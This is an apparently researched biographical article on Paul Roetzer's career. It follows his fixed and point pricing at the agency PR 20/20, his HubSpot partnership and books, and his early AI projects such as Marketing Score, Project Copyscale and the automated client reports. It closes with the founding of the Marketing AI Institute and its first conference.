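# Paul Roetzer's career, from the marketing agency PR 20/20 to the Marketing AI Institute and SmarterX

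## Founding PR 20/20 and changing how an agency charges, 2005 to 2013

Paul Roetzer is an American entrepreneur in Cleveland, Ohio. He founded the marketing agency PR 20/20 in 2005, the Marketing AI Institute in 2016 and later SmarterX, a company that researches artificial intelligence (AI) and teaches people to use it at work. He trained as a journalist and came to AI from public relations, where he had argued for years about how much an agency's hour is worth. Most accounts of his early career come from him or his companies, but a few dated documents and outside sources can be used to check parts of them.

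### The billable hour

Roetzer earned a journalism degree in 2000, according to Ohio University's profile of him. He had started there as a pre-medical student but gave that up after one quarter, according to *Paul Roetzer*, a company biography from Ready North (the name PR 20/20 took in 2022, after he had sold it). His first employer was a traditional public relations firm of about six people. He said in an interview for Agency Management Institute's *Episode 43* that he stayed about five and a half years, while the company biography gives seven. He left in November 2005, so the shorter figure puts his start in the spring of 2000, which fits the degree. He has also dated the job from 1999, so the longer figure may include work he did as a student.

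The firm billed clients for the hours its staff worked, regardless of the results. In *Eliminate Billable Hours* (2011), a chapter of his first book, Roetzer recalls a flat rate of $125 an hour, charged in quarter-hour steps, for everyone from the newest associate to the most senior executive. Staff had a quota of at least five billable hours a day. Other agencies set a different rate for each grade, usually by multiplying a person's salary by two or three to cover overheads and profit, then dividing by the hours that person could bill in a year. With a multiplier of three, an executive who earns $150,000 and bills 1,200 hours costs the client $375 an hour. Roetzer calls this the "salary-rate fallacy". The rate depends on what the agency needs to recover, not on what the client gets. He thinks monthly retainers have the same problem, because the agency still has to convert a $5,000 fee into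 hours at those rates.

Roetzer dates his break with this system to February 2004. His fullest list of complaints is in *An Idea, a Book and an Opportunity for Change* (2011), a recollection he wrote seven years later to announce a book. His first complaint was that billable hours made people worry more about their quotas than about results. Clients also paid more when the work was slow. In his example, a good writer finishes a press release in three hours for $450, while a distracted beginner, with a senior colleague correcting the drafts, needs 7.25 hours and costs $1,262.50 for the same release. He also noticed that clients stopped calling because they would be billed for the conversation.

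His second target was the request for proposals, in which a company invites several agencies to submit plans and pays only the winner. He thought it wasted everyone's time. The interview show Inbound Now, which had him as a guest, described the agencies' complaint more bluntly, saying that the client collects free ideas and then hires a friend's firm. He also thought agencies were too similar and rarely innovated, partly because firms and universities were teaching methods that were decades old. Finally, he objected that agencies measured their work by counting press clippings, the number of people who might have seen them, or what the same space would have cost as advertising, none of which showed whether the client's sales had increased.

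### A menu with prices

Roetzer spent nights and weekends working out an alternative and opened PR 20/20 in a spare bedroom in November 2005, when he was 27. He and his wife had no savings, and a $25,000 loan gave him about six months to make the business pay, he writes in *I Sold PR 20/20, but That's Just the Start of the Story* (2021).

PR 20/20 was almost certainly founded in 2005, although Ohio University gives the year as 2004. The best evidence is an early source, a July 2008 article in the magazine *Inside Business*, which the agency quoted in *Paul Roetzer Featured in July Inside Business Magazine* (2008). The article says the firm opened in November 2005 after more than 21 months of planning. Twenty-one months before November 2005 is February 2004, the date of the critique, so the idea for the firm dates from 2004.

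Roetzer had planned a price list. A press release from August 2007, *PR 20/20 Expands Account Team*, describes the firm as a "retail-agency hybrid" with set prices and more than 100 standardized services, listed in a public guide called The 20/20 Standard. The 2006 edition had 105 services in 19 categories and, according to Roetzer's *Point Pricing* (2016), took more than 600 hours to compile. The firm fixed the scope of a job first and then set a price for it. A sales sheet, for instance, included one original text, one interview and three rounds of revisions. A case study of about 700 words, delivered in 15 to 20 business days, cost $1,000. If a client wanted more than the description covered, both sides could see that it was extra.

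In Roetzer's press release example, the agency could instead have published a set price, such as $600 (a figure invented for illustration), with the hours and hourly rates unchanged.

| | Fast job, 3 hours | Slow job, 7.25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays, billed by the hour | $450 | $1,262.50 |
| Client pays, set price | $600 | $600 |
| Agency earns per hour, billed by the hour | $150 | about $174 |
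| Agency earns per hour, set price | $200 | about $83 |

Under hourly billing, the client bears the whole risk of an overrun, and the agency earns more per hour on the slow job because the senior colleague's corrections are billed at a higher rate. With a set price, the agency bears that risk but keeps the gain when the work goes quickly, and the client who happened to get the fast writer pays $150 more than before. The client gets a predictable price, but a lower one only if the agency passes on some of its savings. Roetzer expected that it would. He thought standard services would become cheaper to produce, small businesses could afford them, and profits could still rise. The software company CallRail warns in *Points-based retainers vs. flat-rate pricing for your agency* (2020) that staff who know extra effort will reduce the return on a fixed fee may stop before the work is as good as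 it could be.

Roetzer called his prices "value-based", and here his own instructions are less radical than the label. He lists seven things to weigh:

- the hours the job should take at peak efficiency
- the revenue the agency needs per hour of client work
- outside costs
- what clients think the service is worth
- whether it brings quick results or lays foundations
- whether it serves as a cheap first purchase to attract new clients
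- how senior the staff must be

But Roetzer writes that in most cases, multiplying the first two nearly gives the price. An agency of five that wants $600,000 a year from 5,880 hours of client work needs about $102 an hour, and it builds its price menu from that rate. Although client invoices no longer list hours, staff still fill in timesheets, which he considers more important under set prices than before because they show which jobs lose money. He gives the example of a $5,000 marketing plan that takes 120 hours, which brings in about $42 an hour against a target of $100.

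The idea was also less new than Roetzer suggested when he told *Inside Business* that standardizing a service business "hadn't been done before". In *Pricing on Purpose*, the pricing consultant Ron Baker counts thousands of professional firms that have stopped billing by the hour and charge by the value the customer perceives. PR 20/20's public menu looks more distinctive, since it gave each item a fixed description and price in a trade where clients seldom knew beforehand what they would pay.

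### HubSpot

The agency at first offered conventional services such as press work, direct mail and events. That changed through HubSpot, a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that sold software for inbound marketing. Inbound marketing attracts customers with useful content, search and social media instead of interrupting them with advertising. In *Why We Bet on HubSpot Six Years Ago* (2013), Roetzer recalls reading about the company in a news article in fall 2007, talking to one of its salesmen and signing up as a customer, unsure how he would use the software or whether he could afford it. By April 2008, PR 20/20 was running HubSpot on its own website and building packages of services for other HubSpot customers who wanted someone to do their marketing.

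Revenue doubled that year. Roetzer gives much of the credit to the partnership and to demand from HubSpot's customers. Looking back in 2016, he said the 2008 packages were not profitable and did not bring clients the results he wanted, neither of which the earlier account mentions. The doubling is therefore good evidence that people wanted the service, but it does little to show that he had priced it correctly.

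In September 2008, Roetzer's team of five went to HubSpot's first conference. He then wrote *Dawn of the Inbound Marketing Agency*, a post urging other public relations firms to make the same move. That December he met HubSpot's founders, Brian Halligan and Dharmesh Shah, and Peter Caputa, a salesman who was pressing the company to let agencies resell its software. Roetzer describes the meeting in *What Marketing Agencies Can Learn From HubSpot's Growth* (2015). HubSpot later turned its trial of agency reselling into a formal program. Halligan's announcement, *Transforming the Marketing Services Industry*, offered partners 20% of the software fee for as long as the customer stayed. By then HubSpot had more than 70 certified partners. In May 2015, by Roetzer's figures, the program had over 2,300 agencies, which accounted for an estimated 40% of HubSpot's revenue.

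Roetzer's biographies regularly call PR 20/20 HubSpot's first agency partner. He dates the partnership to 2008 in his 2015 column and to 2007 in his 2021 account, and in a 2018 interview with the writer Barry Feldman in *Digital Agency Services* he placed it "back in '07, early '08". The dates probably vary because he became a customer in fall 2007 and began selling services around the software in early 2008, and there was no formal program to join in either year. PR 20/20 may well have been the first agency to bundle its work with HubSpot's software, but it was not the first company to try reselling it. *HubSpot's Most Successful Sales Experiments*, a chapter by the company's then head of sales, mentions an experiment with a large reseller before Caputa arrived in fall 2007. Halligan's announcement does not settle whether PR 20/20 was the first agency partner, since the early partner it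 quotes is another firm, Schwartz Communications.

In September 2011, a press release by agency employee Tracy Lewis (Lewis (2011), *Roetzer to Speak at HubSpot User Group Summit 2011 VAR Day*) reported that PR 20/20 had grown from four employees to ten in four years and that its revenue had risen 467%. That is roughly 54% a year, with revenue per employee more than doubling. These are the agency's own figures, published to announce a talk at a HubSpot event, and they don't include dollar amounts or profits. Ready North's *Does Inbound Marketing Really Work* had earlier claimed that the agency's revenue grew more than eight times as fast as the average public relations firm's. That ratio is even harder to interpret, because a small firm can reach it easily when the industry is barely growing.

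### The book, and the pricing model it lacked

On April 14, 2011, Roetzer signed a contract with the publisher Wiley for *The Marketing Agency Blueprint*. The book came out in December 2011, dated 2012, with a foreword by Halligan. In it, Roetzer borrowed Harvard professor Clayton Christensen's idea of disruptive innovation, in which cheap, simple newcomers start at the bottom of a market and move up until they displace the leaders. Roetzer cast the large agencies as the leaders. The newcomers would be "hybrids", small, tech-savvy firms that combined search, content, social media and public relations in one campaign.

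The first two of the book's ten rules are to eliminate billable hours and to become a hybrid. Under the first, Roetzer says at least 80% of revenue should come from long contracts, preferably of 12 months or more, and no client should normally account for more than 20%, because losing a bigger one means dismissing people. He also says an agency should not hand over a detailed strategy until the client has committed to six months, a lesson he learned from clients who bought a cheap plan and carried it out themselves. He allows hourly billing where nobody can predict the amount of work. For example, he would charge a set fee for researching and sending ten pitches to journalists, and hold a block of hours in reserve in case they reply.

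Outside responses were friendly but did not examine the ideas very closely. Adria Saracino, who worked at another agency, summarized Roetzer's conference workshop on the book in *Why Hybrid Marketing Agencies Rule the Consulting World* (2012) and endorsed nearly all of it, including the advice to refuse requests for proposals, hire writers and keep logging hours internally. Roetzer told Feldman in 2018 that he had never received a negative email about abolishing billable hours, though he thought 30 to 40% of agencies still used them.

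Roetzer himself criticized the book's pricing. He told the Agency Management Institute that he "didn't have a better way" when he wrote it, and that much of it described what he thought was theoretically possible. His agency's own pricing supports this account, because it still sold hours while he was telling other agencies to stop selling them. The monthly packages that PR 20/20 launched in July 2010, which cost $3,000, $6,000 and $12,000 by early 2011, included blocks of service hours (Miltner (2010), in *PR 20/20 Introduces Inbound Marketing Service Packages*).

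Roetzer's answer was Point Pricing, which he thought of in late 2012, spent more than a year building and testing, and began moving clients to in January 2014. His later summary gives a launch date of 2013, which falls in the testing period. Clients buy a number of points each month and spend them on projects from a standard list. A short blog post costs every client three points, however long it takes to write. Point values follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The gaps between values widen as the numbers rise, which suits bigger jobs because they are harder to estimate. Nobody has to argue over whether a project is worth nine points or ten, because it can only be eight or 13. The agency at first charged big spenders less per point but later set a flat price of $165, which makes a short blog post $495.

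Roetzer took the idea of points from software developers, who score tasks in "story points", and he liked that points feel like progress toward a goal while dollars feel like an expense. Points changed how the price was presented, but the more substantive change, fixed pricing, was already in place in 2006. Internally, the agency still tracked every minute and had an hourly revenue target, and if three points proved too few for a blog post, it would raise the number to five. Roetzer also saw that a fixed number of points poorly reflects a post's value to the client. A post on a site with 100,000 visitors a month can bring in business, while the same post on a site with 1,000 may find no readers, yet both clients pay three points. Under the first price list, the smaller client even paid more per point.

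Other agencies adopted points, and at least one tied them back to hours. Chatter Buzz's *Point Pricing, Our New Marketing Agency Pricing Model* quotes Roetzer's attack on hourly billing approvingly but sets one point equal to one hour. Its clients still pay a fixed number of points per item, so they remain protected against overruns, but the price is plainly an estimate of time. CallRail thought points suited clients who wanted to shift their spending from month to month, but warned that they worked less well for consulting or for jobs whose scope tends to grow. Roetzer found that companies with revenue above a billion dollars needed persuading because their purchasing departments expected an hourly rate, though he says he always overcame this. The agency analysts at Promethean Research are less optimistic about value-based pricing in general, saying that purchasing departments hated it and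 only a few agencies could make it work.

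## How Roetzer came to artificial intelligence, 2011 to 2016

### The Watson story

Roetzer traces his interest in AI to February 2011, when IBM's Watson computer system beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* He "couldn't stop watching", according to Hal Conick's *How Marketers Can Start Adopting Artificial Intelligence Tomorrow* (2019), an article for the American Marketing Association. Roetzer explained the appeal in *Marketing in the Machine Age*, an online HubSpot Academy class from around the end of 2017. Watson searched a large body of data for possible answers, estimated how likely each was to be right, and answered only if its confidence was high enough. Roetzer wondered whether the same method could decide how to spend a marketing budget, since even the best human strategist works from limited experience.

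He is not known to have mentioned this in anything he published at the time. Ready North's archive of his blog posts has no title about Watson or AI between October 2010 and June 2012. About two weeks after the broadcast, he published *Is Matt Cutts the Most Powerful Man in PR?* (2011), about the Google engineer in charge of fighting web spam. He was already impressed by how much power Google's search algorithm had over businesses, but he didn't mention Watson in the post.

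Later accounts also disagree about what he did next. According to Ohio University, he was finishing his first book when he saw the match, and then immersed himself in AI research. But he signed the contract for that book two months after the match, and he said in the HubSpot class that he "didn't really go all into it until 2015". Also around the end of 2017, he told a podcast run by the software company Act-On that he hadn't really known what AI was in 2011, and that its vocabulary had still been a "mashup of words" to him a year before the interview. A summary at Business 2 Community dates his first thoughts about AI to 2012.

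Watson probably caught Roetzer's attention, but the match did not start years of close study. His earliest known text that discusses AI by name is an excerpt from his second book, *The Marketing Performance Blueprint*, on what is now Ready North's blog. It dates from August 18, 2014, three and a half years after the match. The excerpt doesn't mention Watson and draws instead on *Automate This*, Christopher Steiner's book about algorithms taking over work from people.

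### Steiner's formula

Roetzer says he read Christopher Steiner's *Automate This* in 2012. The book describes how Thomas Peterffy, a Wall Street trader who had taught himself to program, built a machine in 1987 that used NASDAQ data to trade faster than any person could. By the time the book was published, computers were making 60% of all trades with little or no real-time human oversight. To guess which field will be disrupted next, Steiner adds the potential for disruption to the reward for it.

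This is a rule of thumb, since neither quantity has a unit. Adding them isn't quite right either, because a huge reward would then make up for a field that nobody knows how to automate. In his 2017 account, Roetzer applied the rule as though both had to be high. He thought marketing's potential was beyond doubt, because so many of its decisions were or should be based on data. But the reward was smaller than in health care or retail, and few people could do the work. He cited an estimate of 10,000 AI researchers in the world, some of whom the big technology companies were paying millions of dollars. On this reasoning, marketing would have to wait until somebody found it worth the effort. In the 2014 excerpt he was less patient and put marketing where Wall Street was when Peterffy first switched on his machine.

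### Marketing Score and the engine it was meant to feed

By then Roetzer had spent two years trying to automate part of his own agency's work. PR 20/20 had long sent prospective clients an online survey, but senior staff had to read the answers and turn them into advice, and clients couldn't see how their answers led to the services and prices the agency proposed. In August 2012 he announced a free online replacement called Marketing Score in the post *Origins of a Marketing Intelligence Engine*. A private test began in September, and the public version opened at the end of November, according to *Marketing Score Assessment Tool Moves into Public Beta* (2012), although Roetzer later gave the month as December. The podcaster Mitch Joel, who saw the tool early under its first name, Net Marketing Score, described it in *Scaling the Personal Brand with Paul Roetzer* as a way for agencies to "better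 qualify potential clients".

Users entered their company's size, industry, revenue, growth goal and marketing budget, then used sliders to rate 132 factors in ten sections, such as the marketing team, social media and the sources of sales leads. The ratings took 10 to 15 minutes. Users then got charts of their ratings, overall and by section. Roetzer sorted the factors into assets, neutrals and "escalators", his original term for weaknesses that needed more resources (the agency later called them liabilities). The scores were opinions from inside the company, so a confident marketing department could rate itself highly.

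Roetzer called the tool a "marketing intelligence engine" from the start, but he hadn't yet built the part that would make recommendations. In an example from his August post, it would suggest that a fast-growing company consider Yammer, a social network for workplaces, if the company had more than 50 employees, very weak internal communications and no internal social network. That is an ordinary if-then rule, which a person has to write in advance. In November he wrote that the recommendations were still in development and would "likely" arrive in the first quarter of 2013. They evidently arrived much later, because in *What's Your New and Improved Marketing Score?* (2019), agency vice president Keith Moehring presented personalized recommendations as a new feature that his team had spent the past year building.

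Meanwhile the planned engine had grown. In the 2014 book it would take in:

- past marketing results
- benchmarks for the company and its industry
- live analytics
- people's own judgments

It would weigh all this against the company's goals and recommend the actions most likely to succeed, so marketers would edit a strategy instead of devising one. Under the 2012 plans, the software would also forecast agency fees, match companies with agencies and divide up budgets. Marketing Score collected people's judgments and could turn them into benchmarks, but it did not record which actions had worked for which companies. An engine of this kind would need that record most, because without it there is no obvious way to estimate an action's chance of success. Roetzer said in the HubSpot class that he had mapped out how AI could build a marketing strategy but was "still not sure how that happens",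 and thought it was at least five to ten years away.

PR 20/20's *Marketing Score Report Reveals How Gaps Impact Performance* (2013) used the tool's data on 318 professionals and found that most had aggressive growth goals and conservative budgets. In The Brainfluence Podcast's *The Performance Marketing Blueprint with Paul Roetzer*, Roetzer said that 41% wanted to grow by 20% or more, but only 5% had marketing budgets of 20% of revenue or more. The mismatch is less striking than it sounds, because 20% growth need not require spending 20% of revenue on marketing. The respondents had also chosen to use an agency's free assessment, so they may not be typical.

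### *The Marketing Performance Blueprint*

Roetzer used these figures in *The Marketing Performance Blueprint*, which Wiley published in August 2014. He argues that gaps in talent, technology and strategy together produce a performance gap in marketing departments.

On talent, he looked at the ten undergraduate marketing programs that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked highest and found that only Indiana University's required a class in digital marketing, so he advises companies to set up internal academies. The technology gap comes from the number of products on offer. A chart by Scott Brinker, who writes about marketing technology, had grown from roughly 150 companies to about 950 in around three years, and most marketers had no training in choosing among them. The strategy gap is the mismatch between goals and resources, and Roetzer offers the Marketing Score questions as a way to find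 it. On performance, he cites a survey in which only 36% of chief marketing officers had shown with numbers that their spending had a short-term effect, and 29% a long-term one. He had complained about press clippings as a measure of success since his first years in public relations, and he was now making much the same complaint about whole marketing departments.

AI takes up only part of one of the ten chapters in *The Marketing Performance Blueprint*, according to O'Reilly's table of contents. Chapter 6 starts from marketing automation, which is software that carries out marketing steps by rules that people set. For instance, the software may send three emails after a visitor downloads an e-book, but a marketer has written them and decided when they go out. Roetzer objects that such software saves time but doesn't work out what the data mean or what to do next. He contrasts it with Netflix,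 which attributed 75% of what people watched to some kind of recommendation, and with UPS, whose routing system cut millions of miles from its deliveries. He writes that people are limited by their biases, experience and brainpower, while algorithms have an "almost infinite ability to process information". He thanks his colleague Mike Kaput, later the director of the Marketing AI Institute, for research on this part of the book.

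Roetzer cites a 2013 Oxford study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that put 47% of American jobs at risk of computerization but gave marketing managers a probability of just 0.014. The second figure is awkward for his argument, and he replies that existing automation is elementary compared with what is coming. The reply is partly fair, because the figure is for computerizing the whole job, and software could take over many of a manager's tasks without replacing the manager. But it leaves his forecast based mostly on analogies with Wall Street, Netflix and UPS.

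Two reviewers praised the book but didn't discuss its pages on AI. In chiefmartec's *Modern marketing is for underdogs and innovators*, Brinker called it the first mainstream book of its type with an entire section on managing marketing technology, and he welcomed its advice to appoint a chief marketing technologist. He had an interest in its success, since Roetzer was about to give a keynote at Brinker's conference, where every attendee would get a free copy. In HubSpot's *Why You Need to Adapt to Modern Marketing Technology*, a reviewer from another agency, Kuno Creative, called the book a "masterpiece" whose only flaw was that it needed more stories and recent examples.

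A writer at the blog B2B Marketing Directions (2015) quoted the passage on the recommendation engine in full and raised two objections. The first was that data about clicks and purchases show what customers did but often not why. The second was that marketers with plenty of data may become overconfident and dismiss as unimportant whatever they can't easily measure. This is called the McNamara fallacy, after the American defense secretary who relied on quantitative measures in the Vietnam War. Roetzer had left room in his engine for human judgment, which partly answers the criticism. In Marketing Score, however, the judgments came from a company's own staff, who may not know their customers' motives either.

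### Project Copyscale

In early 2015, Roetzer began to write about AI as something companies could already buy. His column *The Missing Piece Of Marketing Automation That Could Change Everything* lists ten companies that had together raised nearly $400 million. It also describes Watson as a system on which other companies could build software. On March 14 he gave a talk, *Origins of the Marketing Intelligence Engine* (2015), at SXSW, the technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. His colleague Taylor Radey named Watson as an example of a marketing intelligence engine in a preview of the talk, *Roetzer to Present Origins of the Marketing Intelligence Engine at SXSW Interactive* (2015).

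Another session at the festival had more effect on what he did next. An editor from the Associated Press and the chief executive of a software company, Automated Insights, described how the news agency had automated its reports on company earnings. Its journalists had been writing 300 a quarter, and the company's software was now writing 3,000. The software used natural language generation, which turns data into written text. Automated Insights was one of the ten companies in Roetzer's column, but he admits he hadn't understood exactly what its product did.

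Roetzer's agency wrote many blog posts for clients and was struggling to produce more without losing quality. In April 2015 he started an internal project, Project Copyscale, to find out whether machines could write them. He loaded sample data into one of the programs, expecting a story, and got a blank page. The agency was already using the same kind of software to produce web traffic reports at the press of a button, but he hadn't realized that someone had to write a template first.

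In the HubSpot class he explained the process with the example of a shop that sells 50 televisions. The shop lists them in a spreadsheet, one per row, with columns for details such as screen size, resolution and price. A writer drafts one description of perhaps 200 words, marks where the data go, adds synonyms for variety, and sets conditions, such as including a sentence only if the screen is above a certain size. The software then produces all 50 descriptions in less than a second. It doesn't learn from the results, so if customers ignore a description, a person has to change the template.

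After about a year of tests, Roetzer concluded that "the answer was no" for blog posts. By his account, a person can write a single text as efficiently as the machine, which is more efficient only when it repeats the text with new data. Earnings reports suit it well because thousands of companies publish the same kinds of figures every quarter. A typical blog post isn't based on a spreadsheet and needs only one version. He did see a new kind of job for people who could both handle data and plan a story around it. He also predicted that within three to five years software would begin to write narratives without this preparation, which proved about right.

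### From building AI to explaining it

In November 2016, Roetzer announced a new blog in Marketing AI Institute's *Introducing the Marketing Artificial Intelligence Institute*. He wrote that before Copyscale he had spent most of three years working on ideas and software for automating marketing strategy with AI. The dates fit Marketing Score, but the only thing he is known to have released in those years was a questionnaire with charts. He added that the agency was still experimenting with AI software, but that he had shifted its focus to telling the story of AI from a marketer's point of view, which it was better qualified to do.

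This was a realistic choice because Roetzer was trained as a journalist, not a programmer, and by his own reckoning the few people who could build such systems were going to Google, Facebook and their rivals. Interviewing AI companies and explaining their products to marketers was close to what PR 20/20 already did. He also taught himself about AI this way. According to the research firm Aberdeen, he told an interviewer that he needed about a year of writing and speaking about AI before he understood it.

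He called the blog a "minimum viable product", a term from software start-ups for the simplest version of a product that can show whether anyone wants it. If other marketers were as curious as he was, the Institute would "grow into something much more". A blog was a cheap way to test their interest, and unlike Marketing Score, it didn't depend on technology he had yet to build.

His description of AI had become more precise. In 2014 he had discussed algorithms and AI together and defined algorithms as instructions that people write and computers carry out. He now distinguished traditional marketing software, in which people write the instructions, from AI, in which "the machine creates its own algorithms". By that standard, neither the rules planned for Marketing Score nor the templates of Project Copyscale would count as AI, although he continued to call natural language generation a type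 of AI.

He had also softened his claims about jobs. In the 2015 column he wrote that many marketing tasks, including copywriting and strategy, were "at risk of being computerized", with likely job losses in some areas. In a similar sentence in the launch post, he described AI as "augmenting" the tasks, and he opened the discussion with an IBM executive's assurance that the technology was meant to amplify human expertise, not replace it. The new wording was better suited to winning over readers who did those jobs. It doesn't seem to mark a lasting change of mind, because a year later he told the HubSpot class that people whose job was comparing versions of web pages would lose it.

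Roetzer mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) only once in the post, in an aside. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Roetzer, who later took the prospect seriously, described it as the fictional AI of films like *Ex Machina* and promised to discuss it another time. No such system existed in 2016, and marketers choosing email software did not need to consider one. But researchers were already trying to build it, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose definition of AI Roetzer quoted in the sentence before the aside.

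## Building the Marketing AI Institute and selling the agency, 2016 to 2022

Roetzer also used the Institute's blog to help him finish a book about AI in marketing, which he was outlining in the summer of 2016. In *The 5Ps of Marketing Artificial Intelligence*, Roetzer (2017) recalls that by the fall he had a beginning and an end but no middle, because he had "no idea what marketers could do now with artificial intelligence". Start-ups were using "machine learning" and "deep learning" in their advertising, and he couldn't tell which of them had anything new to sell. So he and his colleagues asked every company they profiled the same eight questions, which covered how its product used AI, what the limits were and what kinds of customers benefited. They had profiled 27 companies by September 2017. Vendors aren't neutral about their own products, but the interviews seem to have made Roetzer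 more skeptical, since he concluded that many of the products weren't very intelligent yet.

### Mike Kaput and the separation from PR 20/20

Mike Kaput wrote much of the blog. According to All American Speakers' *Mike Kaput*, he has a degree in political science and worked as a journalist and editor in Egypt, then as a freelance writer and marketing consultant. By April 2014 he was a consultant at PR 20/20. MarketMuse's *Marketing AI Profile* dates his interest in AI to 2015, although Roetzer had already thanked him for research on the AI pages of the 2014 book. The same profile, from 2019, credits him with more than 150 articles for the Institute in three years. By then he was its director, and he later became its chief content officer.

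The Institute was still part of the agency in October 2018, when it opened registration for its first conference. Roetzer made it a separate company in January 2019 and kept ownership himself. The staff were less clearly separated. Kaput's author page at the email software company Seventh Sense still listed him as a senior consultant at PR 20/20 in May 2019, and in 2020 Roetzer thanked the agency's team for their work on the Institute's courses. Roetzer was running both companies, but he told Conick in early 2019 that the Institute took nearly all his time. Two years later, the separation allowed him to sell the agency and keep the Institute.

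### The five Ps and the list of tasks

Roetzer used the vendors' answers in a framework called the five Ps, which he first presented at the Content Marketing World conference in 2017. It sorts 42 tasks that AI could do, or might soon do, into five categories. The Content Marketing Institute, the trade publisher that ran the conference, reported on the talk, including his view of how good the tools were in each category.

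| Category | What it covers | Two of the tasks | Roetzer's view of the tools in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Predicting customers' behavior, setting strategy and budgets | Predict which customers will leave; choose topics for articles | Few available |
| Production | Creating and improving content | Write email subject lines; develop ad copy | Not far along |
| Personalization | Fitting content and offers to each person | Recommend products; choose when to send each email | Probably where most of the money had gone |
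| Promotion | Running ads and social media across channels | Adjust ad spending in real time; test headlines | Many experiments, little in use |
| Performance | Turning data into reports and decisions | Score sales leads; write performance reports | "Not very smart yet" |

The categories follow the stages of a marketer's work, so a reader could find a familiar task without knowing anything about AI. They are less helpful for judging how hard a task is to automate. The planning category, for example, includes both "determine goals," which requires deciding what the company wants, and "segment contact databases," which mostly requires data.

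Roetzer's marketer-to-machine scale rates how much of a task the software takes over. In 2017 it ran from 1 (people do everything) to 5 (full autonomy), and he put most of the new AI products at 2 or 3. He revised it around October 2020 in Marketing AI Institute's *Introducing the Marketer-to-Machine Scale for Rating Marketing AI Technology*, this time borrowing from the car industry's levels of automated driving, which depend on what the person in the driver's seat still has to do. The new scale ran from 0 to 4. He rated most products 1 or 2 and said Level 4 did not exist in marketing. Because the numbering had moved down by one, these ratings were equivalent to the 2017 ones, so by Roetzer's measure the typical product had not gained a level in three years.

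Roetzer explained to Conick a simpler method for marketers who wanted to know where to begin. They list every task in the business, then record how much time employees spend on each and how much the company pays for software or outside help. Next they rate each task from one to five for the value AI could add, where one means little or none and five means a good tool would transform the work. They use the highest-rated tasks to make their case to management. Roetzer warned that managers often lose patience. In his example, a company buys an AI tool for placing ads, sees no improvement after three months and $20,000, and gives up on AI altogether.

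The Institute later put the rating step online as *AI Score for Marketers*, in which users rated 49 sample tasks in seven to ten minutes and got a list of suggested vendors. Like Marketing Score, the agency's free questionnaire from 2012, it relied on users knowing enough to give accurate ratings, and someone who doesn't know what AI can do has to guess how much value it would add.

Roetzer's advice on how much marketers needed to know about AI was not entirely consistent. He told the 2017 audience that how AI works was "irrelevant" to them, and showed them an IBM tool that he had tried, without knowing how it worked, on a spreadsheet of the Content Marketing Institute's articles. By 2019 he was urging marketers to ask vendors pointed questions, since many were adding "AI" to their branding without being able to explain it. Asking such questions, or judging the answers, is difficult without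 some idea of how the technology works.

### The automated client reports

Every month, PR 20/20 wrote each client a report on how the client's website and marketing had performed, which took about five hours. The agency handed most of this work to natural language generation software, as Kaput describes in *How AI Tools Dropped One Agency's Reporting Time by 97%*, a 2020 post on HubSpot's blog.

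The software could only read data in rows and columns, so the agency wrote a script that pulled each client's figures from HubSpot and Google Analytics into a Google Sheet. The agency also had to standardize the reports, because the software would have had trouble handling a different format for every client. The staff settled on 12 questions that every report would answer, including how much traffic the website had, which blog posts did best and where new contacts came from.

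They then turned a finished report into a template like those Roetzer had come across in Project Copyscale, with variables for the data, if/then rules for the wording and synonyms for variety.

In the invented sentence "Traffic rose by 12% in May," the month and the percentage are variables. A rule selects "rose" if the change is positive and "fell" if negative, and the synonym list might replace "rose" with "increased".

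After hundreds of tests, the system ran automatically at midnight on the first of each month and produced a complete report for each client as a Google Doc. One employee then checked some of the figures, tidied the layout and sent the report. This took ten minutes per report instead of five hours, a time saving that Kaput rounds to 97%.

The figure covers only the monthly work, not the time spent choosing software, writing the script, building the template and running the tests. Kaput doesn't say how long that setup took. If it took 290 hours (an invented figure), the agency would need 60 reports to recover that time at 290 minutes saved per report, which is three months with 20 clients or a year with five. Maintenance would add more hours whenever HubSpot or Google changed its data.

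The 97% may also depend on what the agency counted as part of the report. In the 2017 talk, Roetzer said that automation had cut the work from eight hours to less than one, a saving of more than 80%, and that staff used the remaining time to add insights and recommendations. Kaput's ten minutes covers checking, styling and sending. It seems more likely that somebody was still writing the advice in 2020, and that the agency no longer counted the time, than that the agency had automated it. Three of the system's 12 questions are about what caused a change. Staff could use a template to report that visits from search engines had fallen, but not to discover that a competitor had launched a better website.

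Besides the time saved, Kaput reports that every client now got the same level of detail. Before, the quality of a report depended on how comfortable the agency's staff on that account were with analyzing the data.

His article calls the system AI, although the Content Marketing Institute's report on the 2017 talk doesn't count filling in blanks as AI. PR 20/20's software could only rearrange wording that the agency's staff had written. Today's language models learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and compose new sentences, so one could draft a report from the same spreadsheet after a request in plain English, without a template, and then answer a follow-up question. Someone would have to check its draft more carefully, though, because a language model can get a number wrong, while PR 20/20's software copied every figure straight from the spreadsheet.

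The reports also show a problem with the marketer-to-machine scale. Roetzer meant it to measure how much work was left for the marketer, not how sophisticated the technology was, but its lowest level depends on the technology. Level 0 is for systems that use no AI and do only what people have instructed them to do. The template fits that description, even though the software did nearly all the monthly work on its own, which would suggest Level 3, "mostly machine".

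His task-rating method handles the case better. The report took five hours per client each month, so an agency with 20 clients would spend 100 hours a month on it, plus whatever it paid for software. The work was repetitive, used data that was already digital and had the same structure for every client, so a rating of five would be reasonable. A blog post might also get a five, since PR 20/20 wrote many of them and automating them would have saved a great deal of time, but Project Copyscale had shown that the software of the time couldn't do it. As Roetzer explained the method in 2019, it rates only value, so it would rank the two tasks equally. A workbook that accompanied his 2022 book added a second test, whether the task could be automated with the right resources, on which the report would score well and the blog post badly.

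### A conference, a pandemic and a round of investment

The first Marketing AI Conference (MAICON) took place in Cleveland on July 16 to 18, 2019. It drew 300 people from 28 states and 12 countries, according to Roetzer (2019), with speakers from companies such as Facebook, IBM and HubSpot. Most sessions covered practical uses of AI, but Roetzer also put an ethics panel on the main stage, moderated by Karen Hao, who covered AI for *MIT Technology Review*. Roetzer told Ohio University that probably nobody had come hoping for a session on ethics, but that he was "not going to let people leave without listening to a topic on ethics". Otherwise, he said, the conference might look as though it was "just teaching people to better predict and influence consumers".

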